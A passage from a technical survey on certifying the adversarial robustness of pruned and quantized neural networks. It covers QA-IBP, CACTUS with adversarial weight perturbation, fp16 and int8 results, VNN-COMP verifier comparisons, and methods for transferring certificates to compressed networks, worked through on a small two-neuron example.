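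C-SAM has the same drawback as HYDRA for someone who needs several sizes. It takes the pruning ratio as an input, so each new size requires another 150 epochs for mask search and retraining. C-SAM's noise could still be useful in CACTUS. A stability loss over noisy masks would expose the shared weights to masks that the magnitude rule never produces, which matters if the engineer later prunes by a different rule. Neither paper tries this combination.

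## Training for quantization

Pruning leaves the surviving weights unchanged, so CACTUS can pass the pruned network's gradient straight back to the shared weights. But the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, and it doesn't exist where the rounded value jumps, which happens at 0.3 and 0.9 with a quantization step of 0.6. Every weight between those two points becomes 0.6, so a small change to the weight 0.5 in the two-neuron network doesn't change the rounded network, and gradient descent on the rounded network's loss would never move this weight.

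*Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) introduces QA-IBP, which runs the quantized network during training and ignores rounding only when computing the gradient. QA-IBP models one fixed integer format. The quantization version of CACTUS keeps full-precision weights and trains them against the worst change of at most η per weight, a range that should include the changes made by rounding.

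### Intervals in integer arithmetic

A layer of a quantized network works on stored integers. It computes the weighted sum exactly, multiplies it by a scale factor (usually a power of two), rounds down, and clamps the result to the format's range (0 to 255 for an unsigned eight-bit signal). Clamping at 0 also applies the ReLU.

QA-IBP passes intervals through the same operations. It computes the centre and radius of each sum as ordinary IBP does, then rounds down and clamps both ends of the interval. This is sound because neither rounding down nor clamping can reverse the order of two numbers. The weights need no intervals because the device will use exactly the stored integers. The activation function must never decrease, which allows ReLU, sigmoid and tanh.

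The two-neuron network can be run this way with signals measured in eighths and weights in halves. The weights 2, 0.5, 1 and −1 become the integers 4, 1, 2 and −2, the input (1, 1) becomes (8, 8), and the constant 1.9 becomes 15 eighths, or 1.875. With ε = 1/8, each input ranges from 7 to 9. The sum for h₁ ranges from 35 to 45 sixteenths, which becomes 17 to 22 eighths after halving and rounding down. The sum for h₂ ranges from −4 to 4 sixteenths, which becomes −2 to 2 eighths after halving and 0 to 2 after clamping. The score of A is therefore at least 17 and the score of B at most 2 + 15 = 17, so QA-IBP cannot certify the input. Ordinary IBP on the unrounded network proves a margin of at least 0.0375 at the same ε. QA-IBP loses the margin when it rounds the lower bound for h₁ from 17.5 down to 17.

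Lechner and colleagues compute the gradient with the straight-through estimator, which rounds on the forward pass and treats the rounding as having slope 1 on the backward pass. Increasing weight 2 slightly would leave the lower end at 17, but the estimator still gives the slope for the unrounded value, 17.5. Small updates therefore accumulate until the weight reaches its next grid value.

Their loss sums, over the wrong classes, the amount by which each class's upper bound exceeds the correct class's lower bound. It drops to zero once the input has a certificate, whereas the logarithmic IBP loss keeps decreasing as the margin grows. In the example, both bounds are 17, so the loss is already zero, although the certificate requires the correct class's lower bound to be strictly greater. Training still pushes the bounds apart because the formula's gradient is nonzero when they are equal.

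### Splitting the input until the proof succeeds

To certify a trained network, Lechner and colleagues combine these intervals with an attack and with branch-and-bound. They split the input box, whereas the branch-and-bound methods described earlier split on unstable neurons:

1. Put the box of allowed inputs on a list.
2. Take a box from the list and push it through the integer network. If the bounds prove the correct class, discard the box.
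3. Otherwise, run PGD inside the box. If it finds an adversarial example, stop and report the input as vulnerable.
4. If PGD finds nothing, cut the box in two along its widest coordinate and put both halves on the list.
5. Report the input as robust when the list is empty.

One cut is enough for the example. When x₁ is 7, h₁ is at least 17 and h₂ is 0, so A leads by at least 17 − 15 = 2. When x₁ is 8 or 9, h₁ is at least 19 and h₂ is at most 2, so A again leads by at least 2. The integer network is therefore robust on all nine allowed inputs.

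The procedure is complete because an integer network has a finite number of inputs, and the intervals are exact once a box holds only one. The proof that it always stops has a small gap. A box can shrink to a single input on which the correct class ties with another and the network breaks the tie in favour of the correct class. The interval test then fails because it requires a strict lead, the attack finds no misclassified input, and the box cannot be split again. Such ties are quite possible with integer scores. Running the network directly on any box that holds a single input closes the gap.

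Completeness is also of limited practical use. An MNIST image has up to 3⁷⁸⁴ neighbours if each pixel can change by one brightness step in either direction, so the verifier reaches its time limit before settling many of the harder cases. Its advantage over earlier exact verifiers for quantized networks is speed, because every step runs on a graphics processor.

The finite grid also allows some robust classifiers that continuous networks cannot represent. Suppose the inputs −2, 0 and 2 have target outputs −1, 1 and −1, and the classifier must be robust up to a distance of ε = 1. A continuous function would have to output both −1 and 1 at inputs arbitrarily close to −1. A quantized network only has to be right at the grid points, and Lechner and colleagues prove that a suitable one exists for any one-dimensional inputs at least 2ε apart. The formula printed in their proof is 0 at every grid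 point, but it can be replaced by ReLU(z − a + 1) − 2·ReLU(z − a) + ReLU(z − a − 1), which is 1 at z = a and 0 at every other integer.

### What QA-IBP achieved originally

Lechner and colleagues trained convolutional networks with eight-bit weights and activations on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing. The weight step was 1/64, and the activation step was 1/32 on MNIST and 1/16 on Fashion-MNIST. They trained on five million batches of 512 images, increasing the perturbation radius from zero to four brightness levels. They limited verification to 20 seconds per image.

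They compared the results with two solver-based verifiers for quantized networks, the one by Giacobbe and colleagues and a faster one from 2021 by Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić. The table gives accuracy without perturbation, then certified accuracy for perturbations of one and four brightness steps, all in percent.

| | MNIST: 0 / 1 / 4 steps | Fashion-MNIST: 0 / 1 / 4 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Giacobbe and colleagues | 97.1 / 92 / 0 | 85.6 / 44 / 0 |
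| Henzinger and colleagues | 97.1 / 99 / 53 | 85.6 / 76 / 36 |
| QA-IBP | 99.2 / 98.8 / 95.6 | 86.3 / 80.0 / 59.8 |

The 99% in the middle row exceeds the clean accuracy because Henzinger and colleagues ran that verifier on only part of the test set, since it was slow. Neither solver was used on a network with certified training, so the table mixes the effects of better training and faster verification.

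A second experiment separates the effect of training from that of splitting. Without splitting, the intervals and the attack left 3.51% of MNIST images undecided at four steps, and splitting reduced this only to 3.47%. On Fashion-MNIST, splitting reduced the share from 19.23% to 18.51%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from training, which produces networks that plain intervals can certify.

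Results on CIFAR-10 were poor and depended on weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. With a decay of 0.0001, the network reached 30.0% standard accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at four steps. Halving the decay gave 39.6% and 20.6%, and reducing it to a tenth of the original gave 83.1% and 0%. Larger networks were also accurate but had no robustness.

Lechner and colleagues traced the failure to clamping. Suppose a signal has the value 40 on the unperturbed image, but its interval runs from −300 to 380. Clamping cuts the interval to 0 to 255, and small changes to the weights don't move either end. The straight-through estimator restores the gradient of the rounding but not of the clamp, so the interval loss gives no gradient through this signal, while the ordinary loss still does. Strong weight decay keeps the intervals inside the range but greatly reduces accuracy. Lechner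 and colleagues suggest letting the range adapt to the intervals and adopting newer forms of IBP training. SABR looks promising because its small boxes would also shrink the intervals.

### The theorem behind adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) was originally developed to make adversarial training generalize better to new images. CACTUS uses it in place of quantization during training. For each batch, it looks for the change Δ, with no entry larger than η in absolute value, that most increases the loss when added to the weights θ. It then updates θ to reduce the loss at θ + Δ. The perturbed network is a smooth function of θ, so the gradient needs no special treatment.

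Write L(θ) for the sum of the ordinary loss and the SABR loss on a given batch, and Q(θ) for the weights after rounding to the nearest multiple of q. Xu and Singh's theorem is that, if q ≤ 2η,

L(Q(θ)) ≤ max L(θ + Δ), over all Δ with every |Δᵢ| ≤ η.

The proof uses the fact that rounding to the nearest multiple of q moves each weight by at most q/2. Since q/2 ≤ η, the maximum is taken over a set of changes that includes Δ′ = Q(θ) − θ, so it is at least L(θ + Δ′) = L(Q(θ)). The paper's main text requires q ≤ η, which is twice as strict as necessary, but its appendix uses q/2 ≤ η.

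The two-neuron network shows how loose the bound can be. Let L be the IBP loss at (1, 1) for ε = 0.1, and let only the four first-layer weights change. The most harmful change lowers both weights into h₁ by η and raises both weights into h₂ by η. The IBP lower bound on the margin is then 0.15 − 3.8η. With η = 0.3, half a step of the coarse grid used earlier, this bound is −0.99 and the loss is 1.31. Rounding the network to that grid gives a loss of 0.68. The theorem holds, but training against the maximum loss means training against a much worse network than the one rounding produces.

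The theorem could give a certificate if L were the IBP loss on the full box for one image. A maximum below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 would then mean that every wrong class scores below the correct one throughout the box, for every set of weights within η. In the example, an int8 grid has a half-step of about 0.006. The maximum loss within that distance is 0.63, so every such rounding of the weights keeps its certificate at (1, 1).

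CACTUS does not compute an upper bound on the maximum loss over Δ. Its gradient steps find some harmful Δ, and the loss there is at most the true maximum. Xu and Singh don't give the number of steps. Training took 365 minutes, compared with 296 for SABR alone, which leaves time for a rough search at best.

Even an exact maximum would bound only the rounded network's SABR loss, which is computed over a small part of the box. In practice, the loss over the full box is much larger. When Müller and colleagues propagated the full box through a SABR network, the loss was much higher than for a network trained with IBP. The theorem also has no term for rounded activations, and rounding activations alone changed the robustness of a small network that Giacobbe and colleagues built.

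Xu and Singh choose Δ to maximize the unweighted sum of the two losses but train on a weighted sum, and the worst Δ for the unweighted sum need not be the worst for the weighted one. If a whole batch shares one Δ, the bound applies to the batch's average loss, not to each image's loss.

### Results under fp16 and int8

Xu and Singh used CACTUS with η = 0.25 to train CNN7, the seven-layer network they also used for pruning. They compared it with an ordinary SABR network rounded after training and with their own reproduction of QA-IBP, trained for int8. The table gives standard and certified accuracy in percent.

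| | Format | CACTUS | SABR | QA-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Unquantized | 99.15 / 98.16 | 99.23 / 98.22 | 99.02 / 98.34 |
| | fp16 | 98.89 / 97.33 | 96.14 / 81.12 | – |
| | int8 | 98.45 / 95.62 | 93.45 / 56.14 | 99.12 / 95.21 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Unquantized | 98.14 / 92.89 | 98.75 / 93.40 | 97.25 / 92.13 |
| | fp16 | 97.98 / 92.55 | 96.24 / 74.28 | – |
| | int8 | 96.07 / 92.01 | 88.25 / 15.23 | 95.67 / 91.24 |
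| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | Unquantized | 75.78 / 60.73 | 79.21 / 62.83 | 71.25 / 58.26 |
| | fp16 | 74.65 / 58.27 | 67.18 / 31.25 | – |
| | int8 | 71.24 / 58.33 | 68.28 / 17.86 | 64.47 / 56.90 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Unquantized | 51.27 / 32.65 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 36.78 / 22.53 |
| | fp16 | 48.16 / 31.89 | 45.35 / 12.11 | – |
| | int8 | 49.38 / 28.81 | 42.18 / 1.12 | 32.57 / 20.75 |

Under int8 quantization, CACTUS's certified accuracy is 28 to 77 points higher than SABR's in every setting. Its lead over QA-IBP is 0.4, 0.8 and 1.4 points in the first three settings and 8.1 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Xu and Singh give no error bars, but the standard deviation between seeds in their pruning experiments was about one point, so only the 8.1-point lead is clearly larger than noise.

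The gains reported for CACTUS at 8/255, 7.2 points in standard accuracy and 8.06 points in certified accuracy, are over different baselines. The standard accuracy gain is over SABR, whose certified accuracy is close to zero. The certified accuracy gain is over QA-IBP, which CACTUS also beats by 16.8 points in standard accuracy.

The quality of the QA-IBP baseline is hard to judge. The reproduction took 312 minutes, about as long as SABR's 100 epochs, so it probably ran for far fewer than the original five million batches. Yet it did much better on CIFAR-10 than the original networks, reaching 56.90% certified accuracy at two brightness steps, while Lechner and colleagues reached at most 34.1% at one. CNN7 uses batch normalization, and Lechner and colleagues list no such layers for their networks. The rescaling may have kept signals within the integer range and avoided the clamping problem.

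The baseline also looks weak next to ordinary IBP. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports 34.97% certified accuracy at 8/255 for a full-precision IBP network, so a quantized version could lose six points and still match CACTUS. A best-effort reproduction of a competitor's method may also be under-tuned, a problem *CTBENCH* found in older baselines.

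These experiments lack an obvious baseline, a network trained with the SABR loss on rounded weights using the straight-through estimator. Comparing against it would show whether the gain comes from AWP or from any training that accounts for rounding.

### The choice of η

Xu and Singh tried four values of η on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table also includes the SABR network, as η = 0, and again lists standard and certified accuracy.

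| η | Unquantized | fp16 | int8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SABR) | 52.38 / 35.13 | 45.35 / 12.11 | 42.18 / 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 53.47 / 36.27 | 45.17 / 28.45 | 42.36 / 16.72 |
| 0.25 | 51.27 / 32.65 | 48.16 / 31.89 | 49.38 / 28.81 |
| 0.5 | 50.87 / 28.50 | 48.24 / 28.14 | 46.29 / 27.86 |
| 1 | 21.25 / 15.42 | 20.45 / 16.72 | 19.66 / 15.89 |

A larger η lowers accuracy before quantization but reduces the loss from quantizing. Under int8, the loss in certified accuracy falls from 19.6 points at η = 0.1 to 3.8 points at 0.25 and 0.6 points at 0.5. At η = 1 there is little left to lose. The best int8 result is at η = 0.25, but it leads the result at 0.5 by no more than a point, and Xu and Singh appear to have chosen η on the same benchmark they report. Before quantization, the network with η = 0.1 does slightly better than SABR, though this difference is also about the size of the noise between seeds.

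### Why does fp16 hurt so much?

The SABR column is hard to believe. Under fp16, the SABR network at 8/255 loses 23 points of certified accuracy, two thirds of what it loses under int8, and on MNIST the SABR network misclassifies three more images in every hundred, even without an attack. But fp16 keeps 11 significant binary digits, so rounding changes a weight by at most one part in 2,048, or 0.05%. For weights between −1 and 1, this error is at least 16 times smaller than the largest int8 error, and for a weight near 0.01 it is about a thousand times smaller. In the two-neuron network, fp16 stores all four weights exactly. Even if every weight and the constant moved by 0.05% in the harmful direction, the IBP bound would drop only from 0.150 to 0.147.

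Other researchers' measurements suggest the opposite. Giacobbe and colleagues rounded the weights and signals of an MNIST network to eight bits, which reduced its robust accuracy by 2.5 points, although at much smaller radii. Xu and Singh's own results are also hard to reconcile, since a SABR-trained ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet lost only 2.2 points of certified accuracy under int8.

The most direct evidence on fp16 comes from Murray (2026), *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Murray searched for inputs whose certificates hold in exact arithmetic but which the network misclassifies under slight perturbation when it runs in floating point. For three dense image classifiers in fp16, the search found such cases at L2 radii between about 0.0004 and 0.009, compared with standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3 for these networks. The search stopped after 30 cases per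 network, so 0.009 is not an upper limit. But the results suggest that fp16 matters for inputs almost exactly on a decision boundary, not for a quarter of a test set.

Murray also built a certifier that accounts for every rounding error, and it certified no inputs in fp16. This does not explain SABR's fall, because α,β-CROWN, the verifier Xu and Singh used, assumes exact arithmetic, and a stricter certifier would not change standard accuracy. Murray's certifier failed because its worst-case bound becomes useless when a sum has too many terms for the format. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that rounding errors are large enough to invalidate many verifiers' proofs, but a single false proof would be enough to support that claim.

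Rounding does have large effects in networks designed to have them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) constructs networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic. They exploit sums such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. Murray added a million to every unit of a last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer, which raised the rounding error about a millionfold and left test accuracy almost unchanged. Nothing suggests that SABR training produces cancellations on this scale.

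The most likely explanation is that the experiment changed more than the stored weights. If the whole network ran in fp16, its largest layer, in which each unit adds up 32,768 products, could accumulate large rounding errors. A running sum of ones in fp16 stops at 2,048, because fp16 cannot represent 2,049 and rounds it back down, so adding 32,768 ones this way gives a sixteenth of the true value. Many accelerators avoid this by adding fp16 products in 32 bits. Alternatively, the verifier may have computed its bounds in fp16, or the conversion may have damaged the batch normalization statistics. Xu and Singh do not discuss the drop, so these explanations are guesses.

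### Why is the best η so large?

For weights between −1 and 1, an int8 grid has a step of 2/255 and a half-step of 0.004. The best η, 0.25, is 64 times larger than that half-step. By the theorem, it covers a step of 0.5, which would leave only the five values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An int8 grid would have a step that large only if a layer's weights spanned a range of 127.5.

If η is an absolute limit, as Xu and Singh define it, training against the exact maximum would also ruin the network. Suppose the 32,768 signals entering CNN7's largest layer average 0.4, which is typical after batch normalization and a ReLU. Moving every weight by 0.25 in the same direction then shifts a unit's sum by about 3,300. Batch normalization might absorb part of this shift, but a network that loses only a few points of accuracy under such training cannot have been trained against the true worst case.

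The results for η = 0.1 raise the same suspicion. That value is 25 times the int8 half-step and about 400 times the largest fp16 error for weights in this range. A network that withstands harmful changes of that size should lose little certified accuracy to rounding, but it lost 19.6 points under int8 and 7.8 under fp16. Either the search for Δ finds changes far less harmful than the worst ones, or the quantized networks differ from the originals by more than the rounding of their weights. The fp16 results for SABR, which involve no search for Δ, favour the second explanation.

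The printed int8 formula also contains an error that would have this effect. It computes the zero point (the offset that aligns the integer range with the weights) in integer units, then subtracts it from a weight without converting. For weights between −1 and 1 and signed integers, the zero point is −0.5, and every weight above about 0.5 becomes 0.496. For weights between −0.1 and 0.1, every weight becomes −0.4. The code cannot have applied this formula to layers with small weights, because the SABR network has 42% standard accuracy under int8, but a milder error of the same kind would explain why a large η helps.

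Alternatively, the code may scale η by the size of each weight, which would make 0.25 a reasonable value. A limit of 25% per weight would be mild for large weights, but int8 rounding can exceed it for weights below about 1.6% of the largest in the layer. Certified training produces many such small weights, and the theorem would not hold for them.

Lechner and colleagues have published their code, so a reader can check what QA-IBP rounds. For an AWP-trained network, four checks would separate the explanations:

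1. Record the largest difference between any original weight and its rounded value, layer by layer. If it exceeds half a step, the quantizer is clipping weights or using the wrong scale.
2. Convert the weights to fp16 and back to 32 bits, and run the network and the verifier in 32 bits. If accuracy recovers, the loss came from the arithmetic and not from the weights.
3. Record the size of the Δ that training finds and the loss there, and compare it with the loss after many more gradient steps.
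4. Repeat training with η at the measured half-step and at about 4, 16 and 64 times that value. The smallest value that Xu and Singh tested is already far above it, so the range where the theorem would recommend η is unexplored.

Until someone has run these checks, the large int8 gain over SABR is weak evidence for AWP, because a faulty conversion could have caused most of the damage that AWP repaired. For a device that computes entirely in integers, QA-IBP is the better starting point, since its training includes rounded activations and its intervals describe the arithmetic the device performs. It needs close attention to clamping on anything harder than MNIST. If only the weights will be quantized, a sensible first step is to round the SABR network correctly and measure the damage, which may be too small to justify further training.

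## Certifying the network that will actually run

The training methods in the last three sections produce weights that should be easy to certify, but they don't prove that the compressed network is robust on the inputs that matter. Running a verifier from scratch is the most general way to prove this and usually the slowest. Faster methods transfer the full network's certificates, cover many compressed networks with one proof, reuse parts of an old proof, or give a guarantee about only most of the box.

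### Verifying the compressed network afresh

A verifier can check the compressed network directly, without reference to the original. Each success fully certifies it, and many failures come with a counterexample. This works after any compression, including pruning with retraining, so it is the default choice unless it takes too long.

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, is the best public comparison of verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools on 3,373 instances in the main track. An instance is one network, one property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN came first and settled 94% of the instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a new tool that a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, was close behind. α,β-CROWN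 also won the previous round, which ranked seven tools (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The set of benchmarks changed between the two rounds, so their scores do not show how much verifiers improved.

The 94% is too optimistic for networks with certified training. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, built a benchmark from six such networks, trained with MTL-IBP, which combines an adversarial loss with an IBP loss. Before the competition, he ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last two columns of the table are derived from his figures. Robust accuracy cannot exceed the certified share plus the undecided share, and the days are calculated for one machine processing the images one at a time.

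| Network | Standard (%) | Certified (%) | Timed out (%) | Highest possible robust accuracy (%) | Days spent on timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 | 1.5 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 | 2.7 |
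| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 | 4.6 |

At 2/255 the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it may be the more robust of the two because one image in seven remains undecided. Comparisons between a full network and its pruned version have the same problem, so part of the 2.8 points that the CACTUS network gained from pruning at this radius may only reflect faster verification. Reports of such gains should include the timeouts for both networks.

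Timeouts also determine how long verification takes. If five pruned versions of the wide network were as hard to verify as the original, their timeouts alone would take 83 days on one machine. At 8/255, five versions would take about a week.

For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 images from these runs, favouring hard ones and including 18 that had timed out. The time limit averaged six minutes. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting, found 11 counterexamples but no proofs.

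Bounds that take little compute are still worth running first. On a benchmark of small fully connected networks, some of them trained with IBP, SuperSimple produced 21 proofs, compared with 25 for the best tools, but across the main track it produced 544, about a quarter of the winner's total.

A "verified" result is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Some entrants also use methods that do not prove the property. SobolBox reports a property as proved when its search finds no violation, and NNV and n2v include a mode whose guarantees are only probabilistic. The organizers would eventually like tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

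Until then, we can test a verifier on problems whose answers we know. One competition benchmark encodes 3SAT formulas as ReLU networks, half of them satisfiable and half not, and another contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. If a deployment depends on the result, running a second, independent verifier on a sample of the certified inputs is also worthwhile.

### Exact integer arithmetic

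Verification is harder when the device computes in integers. A ReLU has two linear pieces, so a verifier has to check at most two cases per unit. A quantized unit also rounds and clamps its output, which makes it a step function with up to 256 levels in an eight-bit format.

The usual exact encoding needs one binary variable for each level. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, number the levels in binary instead, which reduces 256 variables to eight. Eight is the minimum for 256 levels, but a ReLU needs only one variable. Their work targets Ising machines, hardware that searches over binary variables called spins, so they have a strong reason to use few variables.

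Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, proved the PSPACE-hardness result from the first section. They also proposed three techniques that make solver-based verification of quantized networks up to a thousand times faster than earlier methods. Their verifier is still slower than the input-splitting verifier that Lechner and colleagues use after QA-IBP training.

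A verifier for real arithmetic can handle integer networks if it allows for rounding. Rounding down lowers a signal by less than one step, so the verifier can replace each rounded signal with the exact value minus an unknown amount between zero and one step. Its proofs are then sound for the integer network, but the method is no longer complete, because splitting ReLUs does not remove the slack from rounding. In the integer version of the two-neuron network, the lowest value of h₁ was 17.5 eighths before rounding and 17 eighths after. The relaxation would allow any value above 16.5 eighths.

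Verification tools vary in their support for quantized networks. PyRAT's developers say it supports the floor function, which rounds down. In the competition's benchmark descriptions, the closest thing to a quantized network is a set of three traffic-sign classifiers whose weights or signals take only the values −1 and 1. Good results on the other benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how a tool would perform on an int8 network.

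### Transferring the certificate through the margin

Light compression changes the class scores only slightly. If the full network's margin is large enough to absorb the change, the compressed network is robust too, and no verifier has to run on it.

Suppose that, at every point of the box, no score of the compressed network differs from the full network's by more than τ. The score of the correct class can then fall by at most τ, and the highest score among the wrong classes can rise by at most τ. At every point of the box,

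margin of the compressed network ≥ margin of the full network − 2τ

If the original network's proven margin exceeds 2τ, the certificate therefore also holds for the pruned network. The same argument transfers a certificate from a pruned network to its original. Li and colleagues list certificate transfer for pruned networks among their methods for saving spins. Since they want a smaller problem, they presumably run the proof on the pruned network and transfer the result to the full one. Their MNIST network has only 96 hidden units, far fewer than CNN7, so their results don't show that this works at CNN7's size.

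The 2τ rule assumes that all the scores move in the worst direction at once. We can get a tighter result by bounding the change in the margin directly. The table compares both methods on the two-neuron network at (1, 1) with ε = 0.1, where the full network's lowest margin is 0.35.

| Change to the network | τ | 2τ | Largest fall in the margin | Lowest margin after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
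| Weight 0.5 pruned | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Weight 1 pruned | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Weights rounded to step 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

The rounded network passes both tests, because 0.26 and 0.17 are both below 0.35. After we prune the weight 1, the 2τ rule fails but the direct bound succeeds, because pruning only lowers the wrong class's score. After we prune the weight 0.5, the network correctly fails both tests, because it has an adversarial example in the box.

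The transfer also depends on how tightly we bounded the full network. IBP proved a margin of 0.15 and the linear relaxation 0.25, and neither reaches the 0.26 that the rounded network needs under the 2τ rule. Branch-and-bound on the full network is therefore worthwhile if we plan to transfer its certificates to several compressed versions. Verifiers usually stop as soon as the lower bound on the margin is positive, so their saved results may not show whether the margin exceeds 2τ. We can avoid this by choosing a budget for τ in advance and subtracting 2τ from the correct class's score before verifying the full network.

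The bound τ has to hold over the whole box, so comparing the two networks on test images is not enough. Bounding each network's scores separately and subtracting the results is sound but nearly useless, because each range is much wider than the difference between the networks. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, describe a better method, which earlier tools called ReluDiff and NeuroDiff also use. It tracks the difference between the networks layer by layer:

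δₖ = Wₖ · δₖ₋₁ + (Wₖ − W′ₖ) · x′ₖ₋₁ + (bₖ − b′ₖ)

Here δₖ is the difference between the two networks' signals before the ReLU of layer k, δₖ₋₁ is the difference after the previous layer's ReLU, and x′ₖ₋₁ is the compressed network's signal after that same ReLU. W and b are the full network's weights and biases, and W′ and b′ are the compressed network's. The first term carries forward the previous layer's difference, the other terms add the difference caused by the changed weights and biases, and the ReLU never enlarges a difference.

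Plain intervals are enough for this calculation on the rounded two-neuron network. The first unit changes by at most 0.2 · 1.1 − 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.13 and the second by at most 0.2 · 1.1 − 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.04, the values used in the last row of the table. Both limits are exact because each input appears only once in each sum. In a deeper network, the differences that reach a later layer all depend on the same inputs. Plain intervals don't track this dependence, so their bounds become too loose, as they do in IBP. SimCert therefore keeps the bounds on the differences as linear functions of the input.

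Layer-by-layer subtraction requires both networks to have the same shape, but structured pruning changes the shape. SimCert restores it by adding a unit with output zero for each unit that pruning removed. VNN-LIB 2.0, the new specification format in VNN-COMP, can also describe a property of several networks at once, so we can give a verifier the bound on τ as a separate problem.

Margin transfer can also include rounded signals. If the device rounds h₁ and h₂ down to multiples of a, each falls by less than a. Lowering h₂ doesn't reduce the margin, so the margin falls by less than a, and the proven margin of 0.35 is enough for any a up to 0.35. The method suits fp16, fine quantization and very light pruning. Inputs with small margins will fail the transfer even if they are still robust, but the verifier can check those separately.

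### Certifying a whole box of weights

Sometimes we need a certificate before we know the compressed weights, for example because a supplier's software will do the rounding. We can then prove that the margin is positive for every combination of allowed weights and inputs. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng et al., 2020) introduced certificates that cover changes to the weights and connected them to weight quantization. For our purpose, the certificate must also cover changes to the input within its ε-box.

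In the two-neuron network at ε = 0.1, let each of the four hidden weights move by at most d, and keep the output layer exact. IBP with ranges for the weights gives the same bound as in the discussion of AWP. The lowest value of h₁ is 2.25 − 1.8d and the highest value of h₂ is 0.2 + 2d, so the margin is at least 0.15 − 3.8d, which is positive for d below 0.0395. Rounding to the nearest grid value moves a weight by at most half a step, so the certificate holds for any quantization step below about 0.079, wherever the grid points lie, provided that the grid does not clip any weight.

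IBP makes this limit too strict. The true lowest margin over all allowed inputs and weights is 0.35 − 3.6d, which is positive up to a step of 0.194. Even this larger limit excludes the coarse grid with step 0.6, although the network that grid produces is robust. A weight-box certificate must also cover roundings that the real software would never choose.

The same idea covers pruning if a weight's range runs from zero to its trained value. Giving the weight 1 a range from 0 to 1 leaves the highest value of h₂ at 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2, so the IBP bound on the margin is still 0.15. This single proof covers the network with and without that weight. For a network trained with CACTUS, such ranges could in principle certify several sparsities at once, but only if the weights that may be pruned barely affect the bound. Giving the weight 0.5 a range from 0 to 0.5 lowers the bound to −0.3.

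Weight boxes give looser bounds as the number of inputs to a unit grows. Suppose again that the 32,768 signals entering CNN7's largest layer average 0.4, and that its weights run from −1 to 1. Int8 rounding moves each weight by up to 0.004, so the proof must cover shifts of up to about 51 in a unit's sum. Real rounding errors have mixed signs and mostly cancel. If they are independent and spread evenly, a typical shift is about 0.16, some 300 times smaller. The ratio of the worst-case shift to the typical one grows with the square root of the number of inputs, and a finer grid does not reduce it.

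This route therefore suits small networks, such as controllers with a few dozen units per layer, and cases where the weights are uncertain. Ladner and colleagues report that the latest version of NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, handles weight perturbations. Once the compressed weights exist, verifying them directly is easier because each weight has a single known value instead of a range.

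### Reusing parts of the old proof

An engineer who wants to compare ten compressed versions of a network can save work by reusing parts of the original network's proof. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) presents a method for this. While verifying the full network, the method stores templates, which are regions of signals at an intermediate layer that the remaining layers provably map to the correct class. For each compressed network, it adjusts the templates and checks that they still work with the new later layers. The verifier then only has to push each input box as far as the intermediate layer, and the proof is complete if the result lies inside a template.

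The hidden layer of the two-neuron network can serve as the intermediate layer. Let the template be all signals with h₁ at least 2.15 and h₂ between 0 and 0.24. The margin there is at least 2.15 − 0.24 − 1.9 = 0.01, so every point in the template belongs to class A. When we round the first-layer weights to multiples of 0.6, the ranges at (1, 1) are 2.16 to 2.64 for h₁ and 0 to 0.24 for h₂. Both ranges lie inside the template, so the rounded network keeps its certificate. If we instead prune the weight 0.5, h₁ can fall to 1.8, which is outside the template, and the verifier has to continue as usual.

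The method saves no work on a network this small. It helps when many layers come after the template and many input boxes fall inside the same template. Ugare and colleagues reported speedups of up to 4.1 times over DeepZ, the verifier their method builds on.

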